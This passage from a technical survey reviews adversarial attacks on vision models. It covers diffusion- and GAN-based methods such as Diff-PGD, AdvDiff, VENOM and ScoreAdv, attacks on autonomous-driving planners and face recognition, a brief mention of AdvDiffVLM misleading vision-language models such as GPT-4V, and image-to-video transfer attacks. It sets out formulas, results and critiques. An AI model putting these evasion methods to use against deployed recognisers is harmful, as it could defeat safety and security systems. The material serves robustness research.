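Chen, Li and colleagues report that ACA's transfer success rate on normally trained classifiers is on average 13.3 to 50.4 percentage points higher than that of earlier attacks. However, its images look much less like the originals. *SCA* (2024), which proposes a rival attack, reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 11.0 decibels for ACA. That corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 72 on the scale of 0 to 255, whereas limiting each pixel's change to 10 guarantees at least 28 decibels. ACA's LPIPS was 0.597, around four times the values reported in DiffAttack's own tests.

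ACA changes images so much that its success rate depends heavily on whether people still see the labelled object. *SCOOTER* examines this with human judges for both ACA and DiffAttack.

### Diff-PGD and a pixel step through the denoiser

Diff-PGD keeps the optimisation in pixel space and uses a diffusion model only to clean the image before the classifier sees it. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, start from a weakness of ordinary PGD. Its noise lies outside the range of natural images, so a defender can remove much of it by adding a little random noise to the input and denoising the result. This defence is called purification. Diff-PGD puts the same operation inside the attack. Each update has two parts:

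x₀ᵗ = SDEdit(xᵗ, K)

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + η · sign(∇ L(f(x₀ᵗ), y)) )

SDEdit adds noise to the image xᵗ over K diffusion steps, then removes it over K steps to produce x₀ᵗ. The classifier f receives x₀ᵗ, and the gradient passes back through the denoising to xᵗ. Each update changes xᵗ using step size η and then applies the projection Π from PGD. Changes that denoising removes have no effect on the loss, so the attack produces changes that remain after denoising.

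The procedure ends with two images. The last xⁿ stays within the budget ε but looks noisier. Its cleaned version, x₀ⁿ, looks more natural but may exceed ε, because the projection does not apply to it.

Xue and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 16, then placed a purifier in front of it. PGD's images fooled the purified classifier 35% of the time, while the two Diff-PGD images, xⁿ and x₀ⁿ, fooled it 88% and 72% of the time. On four other purified classifiers, PGD succeeded on 17% to 26% of images and Diff-PGD on 28% to 38%. Diff-PGD's large advantage on ResNet-50 is partly due to the purifier using the same kind of denoising as the attack, though for 5 steps instead of 2, whereas PGD used no information about the defence. The smaller gap on the other classifiers is better evidence that Diff-PGD's changes survive purification better.

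Diff-PGD also doesn't have to balance losses as DiffAttack does. Its denoiser keeps the image realistic, so the attack needs only the classifier's loss. An attacker who wants a particular style can edit the photograph first and then make it misleading. Xue and colleagues used a variant without a pixel limit to design printed patches. A patch made from a picture of a cat made the classifier label a backpack as a Yorkshire terrier from various camera angles. They tested only two objects, so the experiment shows that such patches can work but not how often they do.

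### The cost of gradients through many denoising steps

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer it passes through. A pixel-level attack stores these only for the classifier, but an attack through a diffusion model must also store them for each denoising step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. The denoising network is also usually much larger than the classifier.

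Chen, Chen and colleagues measured the computing resources that MI-FGSM, BIA and DiffAttack each used for one 224 × 224 pixel image on the same graphics card. The figures are below, and the time for 1,000 images is calculated from the time for one. BIA's figures exclude the training of its generator.

| Attack | Memory (MB) | Time for one image (s) | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 302 | 0.2 | 3.3 minutes |
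| BIA | 242 | 0.01 | 10 seconds |
| DiffAttack | 14,083 | 29.9 | 8.3 hours |

DiffAttack's 30 updates already require 150 denoising steps, each with a forward and a backward pass, and inverting the photograph further would require more computation. The simplest way to reduce the computation is to use fewer, larger steps. Xue and colleagues give the example of replacing a 1,000-step process, of which the attack needs 100 steps, with a 40-step process, of which it needs 4.

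A more drastic saving leaves the denoiser out of the backward pass. By the chain rule, the gradient at the input x is the gradient at the cleaned image x₀ multiplied by ∂x₀/∂x, which describes how the cleaned image responds to each change in x. The shortcut replaces this second factor with a constant c:

∂L/∂x ≈ c · ∂L/∂x₀

The attacker still runs the denoiser forwards, but stores nothing from it. Diff-PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the value of c doesn't matter as long as it is positive. With K = 3, the shortcut cut memory from about 20 GB to 4 GB and time from 10 seconds to 5. The attack still fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images with a budget of 16.

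The approximation assumes that denoising leaves each change in x almost unaltered. This is reasonable for two or three steps at low noise, which is where Xue and colleagues tested it. They note that ACA relies on the same approximation, but the assumption is much stronger there because ACA starts from a far noisier latent, where a change can affect the whole layout. DiffAttack cannot use the approximation without losing part of its method, because its two attention losses come from inside the denoising steps and need gradients through them.

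### Later attacks and the faults they address

*SCA* addresses the approximate inversion in DiffAttack and ACA. If the starting latent does not match the photograph exactly, even a small adversarial change can alter the picture considerably. *SCA* replaces DDIM inversion with DDPM inversion, which suits a sampler that adds some random noise at each step:

z_{t−1} = μ_θ(z_t) + σ_t · n_t

Here μ_θ(z_t) is the network's prediction, n_t is the random noise and σ_t sets its strength. The attacker first makes noisy versions of the photograph's grid for every step. With both z_t and z_{t−1} known, the equation gives the noise that connects them:

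n_t = ( z_{t−1} − μ_θ(z_t) ) / σ_t

Reusing these stored values returns the sampler to the photograph's grid without the accumulated error of DDIM inversion. *SCA* then perturbs the latent but not the prompt's embedding, because the embedding carries much of the image's meaning. *SCA* also argues that pursuing two objectives at once makes the optimisation harder and limits the attack.

*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (NeurIPS 2025) describes likeness to the original and success against the classifier as competing goals. Its attack, APA, addresses them in turn. It first fine-tunes the diffusion model to reproduce the photograph, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. It then updates the latent or the prompt to mislead the classifier. TRAIL (2025) also adapts the diffusion model's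 weights to each image. Both methods need a separate round of training for every photograph, which a frozen model avoids.

Three attacks from 2026 change where the perturbation is applied or what guides it. HAM perturbs the image along the denoising path instead of only at its start, and LTA optimises a code in a generative latent space. JAD addresses the dependence on a single surrogate by using attention distilled from two classifier architectures. DiffAttack's experiments suggest that this dependence matters. With VGG-19 alone as the surrogate, the attack reduced the other classifiers to a mean accuracy of 37.8%. When Chen, Chen and colleagues added the transformer Swin-B as a second surrogate and dropped the cross-attention loss, the mean fell to 27.6%. Adding Swin-B therefore helped more than the cross-attention loss, which uses the diffusion model as an implicit second surrogate.

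AdvDiffEdit, also from 2026, needs only the victim model's predicted label, as did the earlier search method of Zhao and colleagues.

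## Generating misleading images and scenes from scratch

When an attacker generates an image from scratch instead of editing a photograph, the image's correct label is the class the attacker asked the generator for. The attacker requests class A, using a class label or a text prompt, and steers the generation until the victim model classifies the image as class B.

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, defined the problem in its general form. Let o(x) be the label that people give to a realistic image x, and f(x) the classifier's label. They count x as adversarial whenever

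o(x) ≠ f(x)

whatever the origin of x. Small perturbations of photographs are a special case. In their example, an attacker can put stickers on an existing stop sign, but can also manufacture a new sign with a different font or size that drivers still recognise. No program can compute o(x), so the attacker needs people to check the labels.

### Searching a GAN's latent space for a requested class

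Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN. Its generator g(z, y) turns a random code z and a class label y into an image. An auxiliary classifier c learns alongside the generator to name the class of real and generated images, and the generator learns to produce images that c names correctly. After training, the attacker freezes all the networks and searches for a code z that minimises L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed weights and

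L₀ = −log f(B | g(z, A))

L₁ = (1/m) · Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − r, 0)

L₂ = −log c(A | g(z, A))

L₀ falls as the victim f becomes more confident in the wrong label B. L₁ keeps the code near its random starting point z⁰ by penalising any of its m entries that moves by more than r. Without this term, the search might end at the same image every time for a given class. L₂ falls as the auxiliary classifier c becomes more confident in A. This provides a second check on what the image shows, but it helps only if c and f make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues hypothesise they do.

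They then paid online workers to label the results. Five workers saw each image and either chose a label or marked the image as not legitimate, and the majority vote determined the result. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote was right 99.6% of the time.

The first targets were two digit classifiers with certified defences, which guarantee that no perturbation below a stated size can change the label of a given image. The researchers made 1,000 misclassified images for each digit. The success rate, the share of these images in which people saw the requested digit, was 86.6% for one classifier and 88.8% for the other. It was above 96% for requested 8s but only 48.3% and 57.3% for requested 1s, perhaps because a small addition to a single stroke easily makes a different digit.

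Targeted attacks on three classifiers trained to resist perturbations gave similar results. They succeeded 85.2% of the time on MNIST, 84.2% on the house numbers of SVHN and 91.1% on CelebA, where the classifier sorted celebrity faces into male and female. People shown a generated digit next to a real one picked out the generated digit 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For PGD images that fooled the same classifier about as often, the figure was 92.9%.

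The attack transferred weakly. Song and colleagues tested the MNIST images whose labels people had confirmed on five other classifiers, which still labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of them correctly. A variant that adds trainable pixel noise of up to 0.3, on the 0-to-1 scale, lowered this range to between 63.0% and 84.9%. But 0.3 is a normal limit for a pixel-level attack on MNIST, so much of the improvement may come from the noise rather than the generated digits.

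*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) fine-tunes the generator against the victim instead of searching for a code. The attacker then needs only one forward pass per image, as with the perturbation generators described earlier. About 80% of attacks succeeded, a rate similar to that of Song and colleagues. The method also worked on ImageNet, whose images are 16 times larger than any they had used.

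*AdvDiff* gives a reason why searching a GAN's input codes for adversarial images often degrades the images. The generator is trained only on random codes, so adjusting a code along the victim classifier's gradient may make it unlike any code used in training. The resulting image can be distorted, or can show the target class B instead of A, in which case B is the correct label.

### Classifier guidance and AdvDiff

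A diffusion model offers the attacker many small interventions instead of one large change to a code. At each step the sampler draws a slightly cleaner image from a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and variance σₜ². Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance in 2021 to make such images fit a requested label y better. It moves the mean in the direction that raises a classifier's confidence in y:

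μ̂ = μ + s · σₜ² · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The factor σₜ² follows from Bayes' rule. The distribution of the next image, given the label, is proportional to the original bell curve multiplied by p(y | x). Over a short distance, log p(y | x) is close to a straight line with slope g, so p(y | x) is roughly proportional to exp(g · x). Multiplying a bell curve by this exponential keeps its shape and moves its centre by σₜ² · g. For a pixel with σₜ = 0.1 and g = 5, the shift is 0.05. When σₜ falls to 0.01, the same slope shifts the pixel by only 0.0005. The user can strengthen or weaken the shift with the scale s.

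AdvDiff uses the same formula with a wrong label. It needs a diffusion model that accepts class labels, and leaves that model's weights alone:

1. The sampler starts from random noise x_T and takes an ordinary denoising step towards the requested class A, using classifier-free guidance. The result is xₜ₋₁.
2. The attacker adds s · σₜ² · ∇ log p_f(B | xₜ₋₁), where p_f is the victim's confidence, and passes the sum to the next step.
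3. When the image x₀ is complete, the attacker computes the victim's gradient on it and adds a · σ̄_T² · ∇ log p_f(B | x₀) to the initial noise, where a is a second scale.
4. Sampling starts again from the corrected noise. On ImageNet the attacker makes five such runs and keeps an image that the victim labels B.

The correction to the initial noise makes up for a weakness in the second step. The victim model was trained on clean images and cannot classify the very noisy images early in sampling, so its gradient on them is of little use. Its gradient on the finished image is reliable, but the attacker applies it to the initial noise as if changing the noise would change the image in the same way. This rough approximation avoids backpropagating through the whole sampler, which makes DiffAttack so computationally demanding.

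### AdvDiffuser and PGD inside each step

*AdvDiffuser* intervenes at the same points but runs a short PGD attack each time. After a denoising step, the attacker changes the partly formed image to raise the victim's loss on A, staying within a Euclidean distance proportional to the noise variance of that step. The PGD loop stops as soon as the victim's label is wrong or, on ImageNet, after 25 updates. The next denoising step removes some of what looks unnatural.

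The two attacks differ in their aim and in the size of their changes. AdvDiffuser only pushes the image away from A, while AdvDiff pulls it towards B. AdvDiff's change is proportional to the gradient of log p_f(B), which shrinks as the victim's confidence in B rises. At 1% confidence, the gradient with respect to the score for B is 0.99, and at 99% it is 0.01. AdvDiffuser's PGD steps use only the sign of the gradient, so they stay the same size until the loop ends.

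AdvDiffuser's main test of images made from scratch used the CelebA task and the same classifier as Song and colleagues. It reports a success rate of 99.1% and an FID of 8.4, compared with 91.1% and 15.6 for the AC-GAN. The 91.1% matches Song and colleagues' published figure, which excludes images that people labelled differently. If the 99.1% counts only the classifier's errors, the two success rates measure different things.

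*AdvDiff* compares the attacks on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 as the victim and its own implementation of AdvDiffuser. The last column gives the FID of images the same generator produces without an attack.

| Attack | Success rate (%) | FID | FID without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent search in BigGAN | 96.8 | 25.4 | 19.3 |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4 | 26.8 | 12.3 |
| AdvDiff, targeted | 99.8 | 16.2 | 12.3 |
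| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5 | 22.8 | 12.3 |

All four attacks nearly always fool the victim, so image quality is a more useful comparison. Targeted AdvDiff raised the FID least and took 9.2 seconds per image, compared with 38.6 for AdvDiffuser. But a set of images meant to show mushrooms could still have a good FID if some showed other realistic objects instead. *AdvDiff* relies on these scores and includes no vote like the one Song and colleagues held.

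The targeted version's images are of higher quality but transfer less well to other models. They fooled ViT-B, a transformer, in 17.8% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the untargeted version's images.

### Asking for the image in words

AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser take a class label from the diffusion model's fixed list. With Stable Diffusion, the attacker can instead describe the picture, for example "a robin on a snowy branch". SD-NAE (2024) changes the prompt's embedding but not the denoising steps. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) describes a related attack, SD-MIAE, which converts a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a hamster" into one embedding per word or word fragment, then optimises those that carry the class name until the resulting picture misleads the classifier. The weakness of this approach is that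 the class name's embedding also makes the model draw a hamster, so changing it may mislead the classifier by producing something else.

Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, leave the prompt unchanged and guide the denoising steps, as AdvDiff does. They add two controls to keep the guidance from spoiling the picture. The first is momentum, which replaces the current gradient gₜ with a running average:

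vₜ = β · vₜ₊₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ

Here vₜ₊₁ is the average from the previous step, since t counts down during sampling. With β = 0.5, gradients of 1, −1 and 1 for one entry become 1, 0 and 0.5, so opposing gradients partly cancel. The second control switches the guidance on and off. The attacker decodes the partly denoised latent and feeds the resulting image to the victim model. The guidance stops if the model already predicts B and resumes if later denoising restores the correct prediction. After two failed runs, the guidance stays on throughout.

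The switch accounts for most of the gain in quality. The FID was 36.1 with neither control, 32.5 with momentum alone, 15.1 with the switch alone and 14.5 with both. The success rate stayed above 98% in all four versions, so most of the guidance that the switch removed had been unnecessary.

#### A comparison on one generator

Earlier studies compared attacks built on different diffusion models. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues rebuilt AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser on the Stable Diffusion model that SD-NAE and VENOM use, and gave every attack the same prompts and starting noise. They used each attack to generate 2,330 images meant to fool a ResNet-50. The table gives success rates in per cent and FID, which here measures the distance from images generated from the same noise without an attack.

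| Attack | ResNet-50 (white-box) | Inception-v3 | ViT | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-NAE | 55.2 | 57.3 | 50.9 | 27.8 |
| AdvDiffuser | 31.4 | 41.1 | 33.1 | 21.3 |
| AdvDiff | 98.8 | 60.7 | 42.5 | 34.3 |
| VENOM | 99.2 | 50.4 | 35.0 | 14.5 |

AdvDiff has the worst FID here, although it had the best in its own tests. AdvDiffuser's success rate is a third of what *AdvDiff* reported for it. These attacks evidently depend on the diffusion model and on settings that do not carry over between models.

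SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser fool Inception-v3 more often than ResNet-50, the model their images were made to fool. Attacks rarely transfer to another model with a higher success rate than on the original. A simpler explanation is that many of the images no longer show the requested object, so any competent classifier would disagree with the prompt. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues say that nearly half the images from these two attacks are invalid, and that only the white-box figures are reliable unless people remove the invalid images.

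The success rates may also include images that would have been misclassified without any attack. Stable Diffusion generates the wrong subject for some ImageNet labels, such as "drake" and "black widow", so the researchers dropped every label for which ResNet-50 misclassified a sample image. This left 466 of 1,000 labels, but ResNet-50 still correctly classified only 72% of the images generated without an attack. If ViT also misclassifies about 28% of such images, and the success rates include them, guidance accounts for only about 7 percentage points of VENOM's 35% success rate on ViT.

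### ScoreAdv and the return of a reference image

*ScoreAdv* uses the same two formulas as AdvDiff, one for the denoising steps and one for the initial noise. It takes class labels and not text. Its main addition is an optional reference photograph. A saliency map m marks the parts of the photograph that most affect the victim's score for the correct class, with values from 0 to 1. After each step, the attacker adds the matching amount of noise to the photograph and blends it in:

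xₜ₋₁ = (1 − m) · x̃ₜ₋₁ + m · x^ref_{t−1}

where x̃ₜ₋₁ is the guided image. The main object therefore comes mostly from the photograph, while the attack can change the surroundings freely. AdvDiffuser has a similar option, and its ImageNet results depend on it.

ScoreAdv makes the map by running the victim model on copies of the photograph with different regions masked and measuring how much each region raises the score. This gave better results than maps based on gradients. With ResNet-50 as the victim, the attack had a success rate of 97.6% and an FID of 44.9, compared with 92.6% and 56.8 for the most common gradient method.

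ScoreAdv was tested mainly on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. Its image-quality scores include an LPIPS of 0.124, which requires an original for comparison, so they describe edited photographs, not pictures generated from scratch. ScoreAdv images computed on ResNet-50 fooled nine other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average, compared with 49.7% for AdvDiff and 45.6% for AdvDiffuser. The lead was larger with other surrogates. With VGG19, for example, ScoreAdv reached 50.9% and AdvDiff 43.7%. Although ScoreAdv is a targeted attack, these rates seem to count any wrong label, because DiffAttack scores 45.6% in the same table and almost never produces a chosen label on a model it was not computed on.

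The success rates reported for AdvDiff vary so much between works that margins of a few points between attacks mean little. The table lists the rates, in per cent, from the three works that tested AdvDiff with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Test of AdvDiff | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests, targeted | 99.8 | 14.9 | 17.8 |
| Original tests, untargeted | 99.5 | 42.7 | 36.0 |
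| VENOM tests, from noise | 98.8 | 60.7 | 42.5 |
| VENOM tests, from photographs | 99.8 | 36.5 | 12.8 |
| ScoreAdv tests | 92.1 | 47.2 | 40.4 |

The rates on ViT range from 12.8% to 42.5%. ScoreAdv's advantage over VENOM on the same model, 40.1% to 17.2%, is also doubtful, because the three transfer rates that *ScoreAdv* lists for VENOM, on Inception-v3, ViT-B and an MLP, are identical to those Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues published for a different set of photographs.

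ScoreAdv can also attack face recognition by trying to make a system match the generated image to a chosen person. The gradient then comes from the similarity between that person's photograph and the current prediction of the finished face, so the recogniser does not have to process a noisy image. With one recogniser as the surrogate, the attack fooled another, FaceNet, on 83.9% of faces from one collection, compared with 26.3% for the best earlier attack. On a second collection, the figures were 55.0% and 27.6%. People need to check these results even more than the ImageNet ones, because a generated face might match the chosen person simply by looking like them.

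AdvDiffVLM, a 2024 attack on vision-language models, steers the denoising steps with combined gradients from several CLIP models to move the image's meaning towards that of a chosen target. It starts from a noised photograph, so it falls between editing an image and generating one from scratch. In its developers' tests, it was 5 to 10 times faster than earlier transfer attacks and misled commercial systems including GPT-4V, which newer models have since replaced.

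### Failures found by selection

Classifiers misread many generated pictures without any attack, as the 28% error rate on Stable Diffusion's ordinary output shows. A researcher can therefore collect failures by generating many varied images and keeping those that models get wrong, without using gradients or adjusting the images. These failures often share a name with images generated as deliberate attacks. "Natural adversarial examples" first meant unaltered photographs that classifiers misread, but Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues use the term for images that they generate from noise, using the victim model to guide the process.

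ImageNet-D, a benchmark from 2024, contains images selected from the output of Stable Diffusion, which was prompted for objects from 113 categories with unusual backgrounds, textures or materials. It includes only images that several surrogate models all misclassified and in which people then confirmed that the requested object was present. The resulting 4,835 images reduced accuracy by up to 60% in models ranging from ResNet classifiers to CLIP and the vision-language model MiniGPT-4.

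The low accuracy does not measure how often such models fail on unusual pictures, because the makers discarded the ones that the surrogates recognised. It does show that different models share many failures, since the tested models also struggled with images chosen because they misled other models. Selection also makes the causes of errors easier to identify than guidance does. The prompt records what was unusual about each picture, so a researcher can compare errors caused by backgrounds with errors caused by materials. A guided image may contain both a visible oddity and a pattern fitted to the victim, and it is hard to tell which caused the error.

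### Generated driving scenes

In a driving scene, the attacker can also vary what other road users do. Challenger, a 2025 framework, starts with scenes from nuScenes, a collection of drives filmed by several cameras on a car. It searches for a path that another vehicle could physically follow and that would endanger the car under test, for example by cutting in, changing lane suddenly, tailgating or entering a blind spot. A generative model then renders the manoeuvre as realistic video from each camera's viewpoint.

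The attack targeted four systems that turn camera images directly into a planned path: UniAD, VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. The generated scenes raised their collision rates significantly, and manoeuvres found for one system often worked against others. All the tests took place in simulation.

Scenes like these largely avoid the problem of deciding the correct label. The search fixes the position of every vehicle, so a program can check whether the planned path leads to a collision, and nobody has to label the images. The cause of a collision is harder to determine. The system may have failed to see the other vehicle, seen it and planned badly, or reacted to a flaw in the rendered video. Rendering the vehicle's original, harmless path with the same generative model would help separate the effect of the manoeuvre from that of the rendering.

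## Using image models to attack video recognisers

A video recogniser takes a clip, an ordered series of frames, and returns a label for the action it shows, such as "catching or throwing baseball". Most tests use two collections of short clips, UCF-101 (13,320 clips of 101 actions) and Kinetics-400 (about 240,000 clips of 400 actions). Many recognisers are 3D convolutional networks, whose filters cover a small area of several frames at once, so they can respond to movement as well as appearance.

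Video models are harder to obtain than image classifiers and cost more to train, so several attackers have tried to attack them without using one as a surrogate. Wei and colleagues presented I2V at CVPR in 2022. It is a pixel-level attack that uses no generative model, and its only surrogate is an ImageNet classifier. Later attacks use the order of the frames, which I2V ignores, and some replace its optimisation with a generative network.

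### How I2V perturbs a clip

I2V works on each frame x separately:

1. The attacker passes the frame through the image classifier up to a middle layer l and stores the features g_l(x).
2. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which starts at 0.01 for every pixel value on the scale of 0 to 255.
3. An optimiser adjusts δ 60 times to make the perturbed frame's features as unlike the stored ones as possible.
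4. A clip holds every pixel value within 16 of the original.

After perturbing every frame, the attacker puts them back in their original order. The third step solves

minimise cos( g_l(x + δ), g_l(x) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Starting δ at 0.01 matters because the cosine similarity is at its maximum of 1 when δ is zero, so the gradient there is zero and gives the optimiser no direction. BIA uses the same cosine similarity to train a generator.

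The loss needs no labels, which is useful here because an ImageNet classifier has no category for throwing a baseball, and so no correct label whose score the attacker could lower. However, the attacker must optimise each clip separately. At 60 updates per frame, a 32-frame clip takes 1,920 forward and backward passes through the classifier.

### Whether orthogonal features must change the label

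Wei and colleagues explain the attack by the angle between the clean and perturbed features, which are orthogonal when their cosine is zero. In a classifier's last layer, the score for label y is the dot product W_y · g of a weight vector W_y and the features g. If the classifier labels the clean image correctly, W_y and g should point in nearly the same direction, so features orthogonal to g should give label y a low score.

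How high a feature orthogonal to the clean one can score depends on how closely the weight vector aligns with the clean feature. Suppose the clean feature is (0.8, 0.6). If the weight vector is also (0.8, 0.6), the clean feature scores 1 and an orthogonal feature scores 0. If the weight vector is (1, 0), the clean feature scores 0.8, but the orthogonal feature (0.6, −0.8) still scores 0.6. In general, if all the vectors have length 1 and c is the cosine between the weight vector and the clean feature, an orthogonal feature can score up to √(1 − c²), which is 0.14 for c = 0.99 and 0.6 for c = 0.8.

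Many networks produce only non-negative features, which rules out (0.6, −0.8), but the argument still fails. For example, if the clean feature is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the label's weight vector is (0.8, 0, 0.6), the clean score is 0.64. The orthogonal feature (0, 0, 1) still scores 0.6, because the label also has weight on a unit that is inactive for the clean image. Whether the prediction changes then depends on the other labels' scores.

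The argument also concerns the last layer of the image classifier, but I2V perturbs a middle layer, which worked better in tests than the early or late layers. The video model it attacks is also a different network with different labels. The case for I2V therefore depends on whether image and video models respond similarly to a perturbation.

### Evidence that image and video features move together

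Wei and colleagues first compared the features directly. They averaged the features of 400 Kinetics clips in each model and found that the image and video models' features were similar "to a certain extent". They chose the image layers that gave the highest similarity. Even without this selection, a high cosine between averaged features would be weak evidence, because such features are usually non-negative. Two long lists of unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75.

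In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues reversed the direction of I2V. They computed perturbations on a video model, NL-101, and added them to the frames. The perturbations changed the activity of many of the 2,048 channels in the last feature layer of both NL-101 and ResNet-101, an image classifier, so some perturbations affect both kinds of model. The two networks did not share inherited weights, because the team trained its video models from scratch on Kinetics.

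In the most direct test, Wei and colleagues measured the cosine between clean and perturbed features at each update of I2V, both in the image model and in the video model NL-101. The two series had a correlation close to 1 for all four image models. They conclude that the attack makes the video features orthogonal too, but a correlation cannot show this. If the image model's cosine falls from 1 to 0.5 to 0 while the video model's falls from 1 to 0.95 to 0.9, the correlation is exactly 1, although the video features are still far from orthogonal. The experiment does show that both sets of features move away from their starting points together.

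### I2V's success rates

Success against actual victim models is better evidence. Wei and colleagues attacked six video models, two each of the Non-local, SlowFast and TPN designs. They used one clip per action and kept only clips that all six models classified correctly, which gave 101 clips from UCF-101 and 400 from Kinetics-400. The table gives the mean success rate over the six models, in per cent, at a budget of 16. The baseline is dispersion reduction, an earlier attack that makes a surrogate's features more uniform by lowering their standard deviation.

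| Image surrogate | Dispersion reduction, UCF-101 | I2V, UCF-101 | Dispersion reduction, Kinetics-400 | I2V, Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 20.8 | 42.7 | 34.7 | 58.2 |
| SqueezeNet | 14.2 | 38.6 | 28.2 | 54.3 |
| VGG-16 | 17.3 | 35.8 | 27.5 | 55.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 20.3 | 62.0 | 41.4 | 75.0 |
| All four together | – | 65.68 | – | 77.88 |

The ensemble attack, ENS-I2V, minimises the sum of the four models' cosines. It has the highest average success rates, but most of its success seems to come from ResNet-101, which alone comes within four percentage points of the ensemble on both collections. Against one victim, TPN-101 on UCF-101, ResNet-101 alone had a success rate of 61.4%, compared with 52.5% for the ensemble.

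ResNet-101 has an advantage because all six victims are built around a 3D ResNet with 50 or 101 layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that the 2D and 3D versions have more similar features. The other three surrogates give a better idea of what to expect when the attacker does not know the victim's design. Attacks using them succeeded on 36% to 58% of clips. None of the tests included a video transformer.

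Wei and colleagues also compared ENS-I2V with attacks that used a video model as the surrogate. ENS-I2V did much better than attacks computed on Non-local or SlowFast models, but on Kinetics the attacks computed on TPN-101 were stronger. The researchers suggest this is because Kinetics contains more motion, which TPN-101 captures well and image models cannot capture. This explanation is incomplete, since I2V succeeds more often on Kinetics than on UCF-101. The victim models also classify only 75% to 80% of clean clips correctly on Kinetics, compared with 81% to 90% on UCF-101, so their correct answers on Kinetics may be easier to overturn.

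### Adding interaction between frames

I2V treats a clip as an unordered set of pictures, so shuffling the frames before the attack and restoring their order afterwards would not change the result. *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wang, Guo and Wang, 2023) proposed an attack, GLCE, that changes this in two ways while still using only image classifiers and a budget of 16.

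The first addition blends frames. Instead of comparing a frame with its own perturbed version, the attacker averages two randomly chosen frames, i and j, and compares the clean average with the perturbed one:

L_G = average of cos( g_l(½(xᵢ + xⱼ)), g_l(½(xᵢ + δᵢ + xⱼ + δⱼ)) )

The gradient for δᵢ now also depends on the contents of frame j. A perturbation that lowers this loss has to work at half strength on a mixture of two frames, so it is less likely to depend on details of a single frame.

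The second addition makes neighbouring frames look unrelated:

L_L = average of cos( g_l(xᵢ + δᵢ), g_l(xᵢ₊₁ + δᵢ₊₁) )

Neighbouring frames of a real clip usually have very similar features, and a video model can use the small differences to recognise movement. Lowering L_L removes this similarity. The total loss is L_G + 0.01 · L_L, and raising the weight on L_L to 0.1 made the attack slightly weaker than I2V.

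This second term only makes sense if image and video models agree on how similar two neighbouring frames are. Wang and colleagues measured this similarity on 400 Kinetics clips with four image models and the video model TPN-101. The image models' correlations with TPN-101 ranged from 0.91 for AlexNet to 0.997 for ResNet-101. These measurements used natural differences between frames, which makes them stronger evidence of agreement than a correlation between two series that an optimiser is lowering at the same time.

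The table shows how much each addition contributed on Kinetics. The figures are mean success rates, in per cent, over the same six types of victim.

| Image surrogate | I2V, repeated | With blending | With the neighbour term | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57.8 | 59.3 | 58.8 | 62.3 |
| SqueezeNet | 55.4 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 62.3 |
| VGG-16 | 56.4 | 66.0 | 58.8 | 70.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 75.8 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 79.6 |

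Blending accounts for most of the improvement. The neighbour term alone added one or two percentage points for three surrogates and slightly weakened the attack with SqueezeNet, although on UCF-101 with ResNet-101 it raised success from 61.2% to 67.3%. With all four surrogates together, GLCE reached 82.29% on Kinetics and 72.61% on UCF-101. The I2V ensemble reached 78.83% and 68.16% when Wang and colleagues repeated it.

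They also returned to the comparison with TPN-101. The attacks that beat I2V there had help from a fine-tuning step, a version of the Intermediate Level Attack described earlier. The table gives mean percentage success rates on Kinetics. MI-FGSM and TAP both use TPN-101. TAP here is a pixel-level attack from 2018, not the generator of the same name.

| Attack | Surrogate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
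| MI-FGSM | TPN-101 | 52.50 |
| MI-FGSM, fine-tuned | TPN-101 | 81.06 |
| TAP (2018) | TPN-101 | 67.75 |
| TAP (2018), fine-tuned | TPN-101 | 82.63 |
| I2V | DenseNet-121 | 81.69 |
| GLCE | DenseNet-121 | 84.00 |
| GLCE | DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101 | 85.50 |

Without fine-tuning, the attacks computed on the video model are much weaker than I2V. A better image surrogate also removes most of I2V's disadvantage. The remaining differences are too small to rank the attacks, partly because the averages may not cover the same victims. The averages exclude victims that share the surrogate's architecture, which removes the two TPN models for attacks computed on TPN-101 but perhaps not for attacks computed on image models. The TPN models were the easiest victims for I2V. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, I2V succeeded on 75.0% of clips over all six victims but 68.1% without the TPN models.

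### One perturbation for every clip

GLCE still needs a new optimisation for each clip. *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2023) instead computes a universal perturbation, one short sequence of noise that an attacker can add to any clip. The attack, BTC-UAP, computes this noise from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each category, without using any video or video model.

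The perturbation has 32 frames, δ₁ to δ₃₂. For each photograph x, the attacker updates one of these frames to lower the sum of two losses:

L_adv = Σₖ cos( F(x + ηₖ), F(x + δₙ) )

L_temp = Σⱼ cos( F(x + δₙ), F(x + δₙ₊ⱼ) ), with j = −2, −1, 1 and 2

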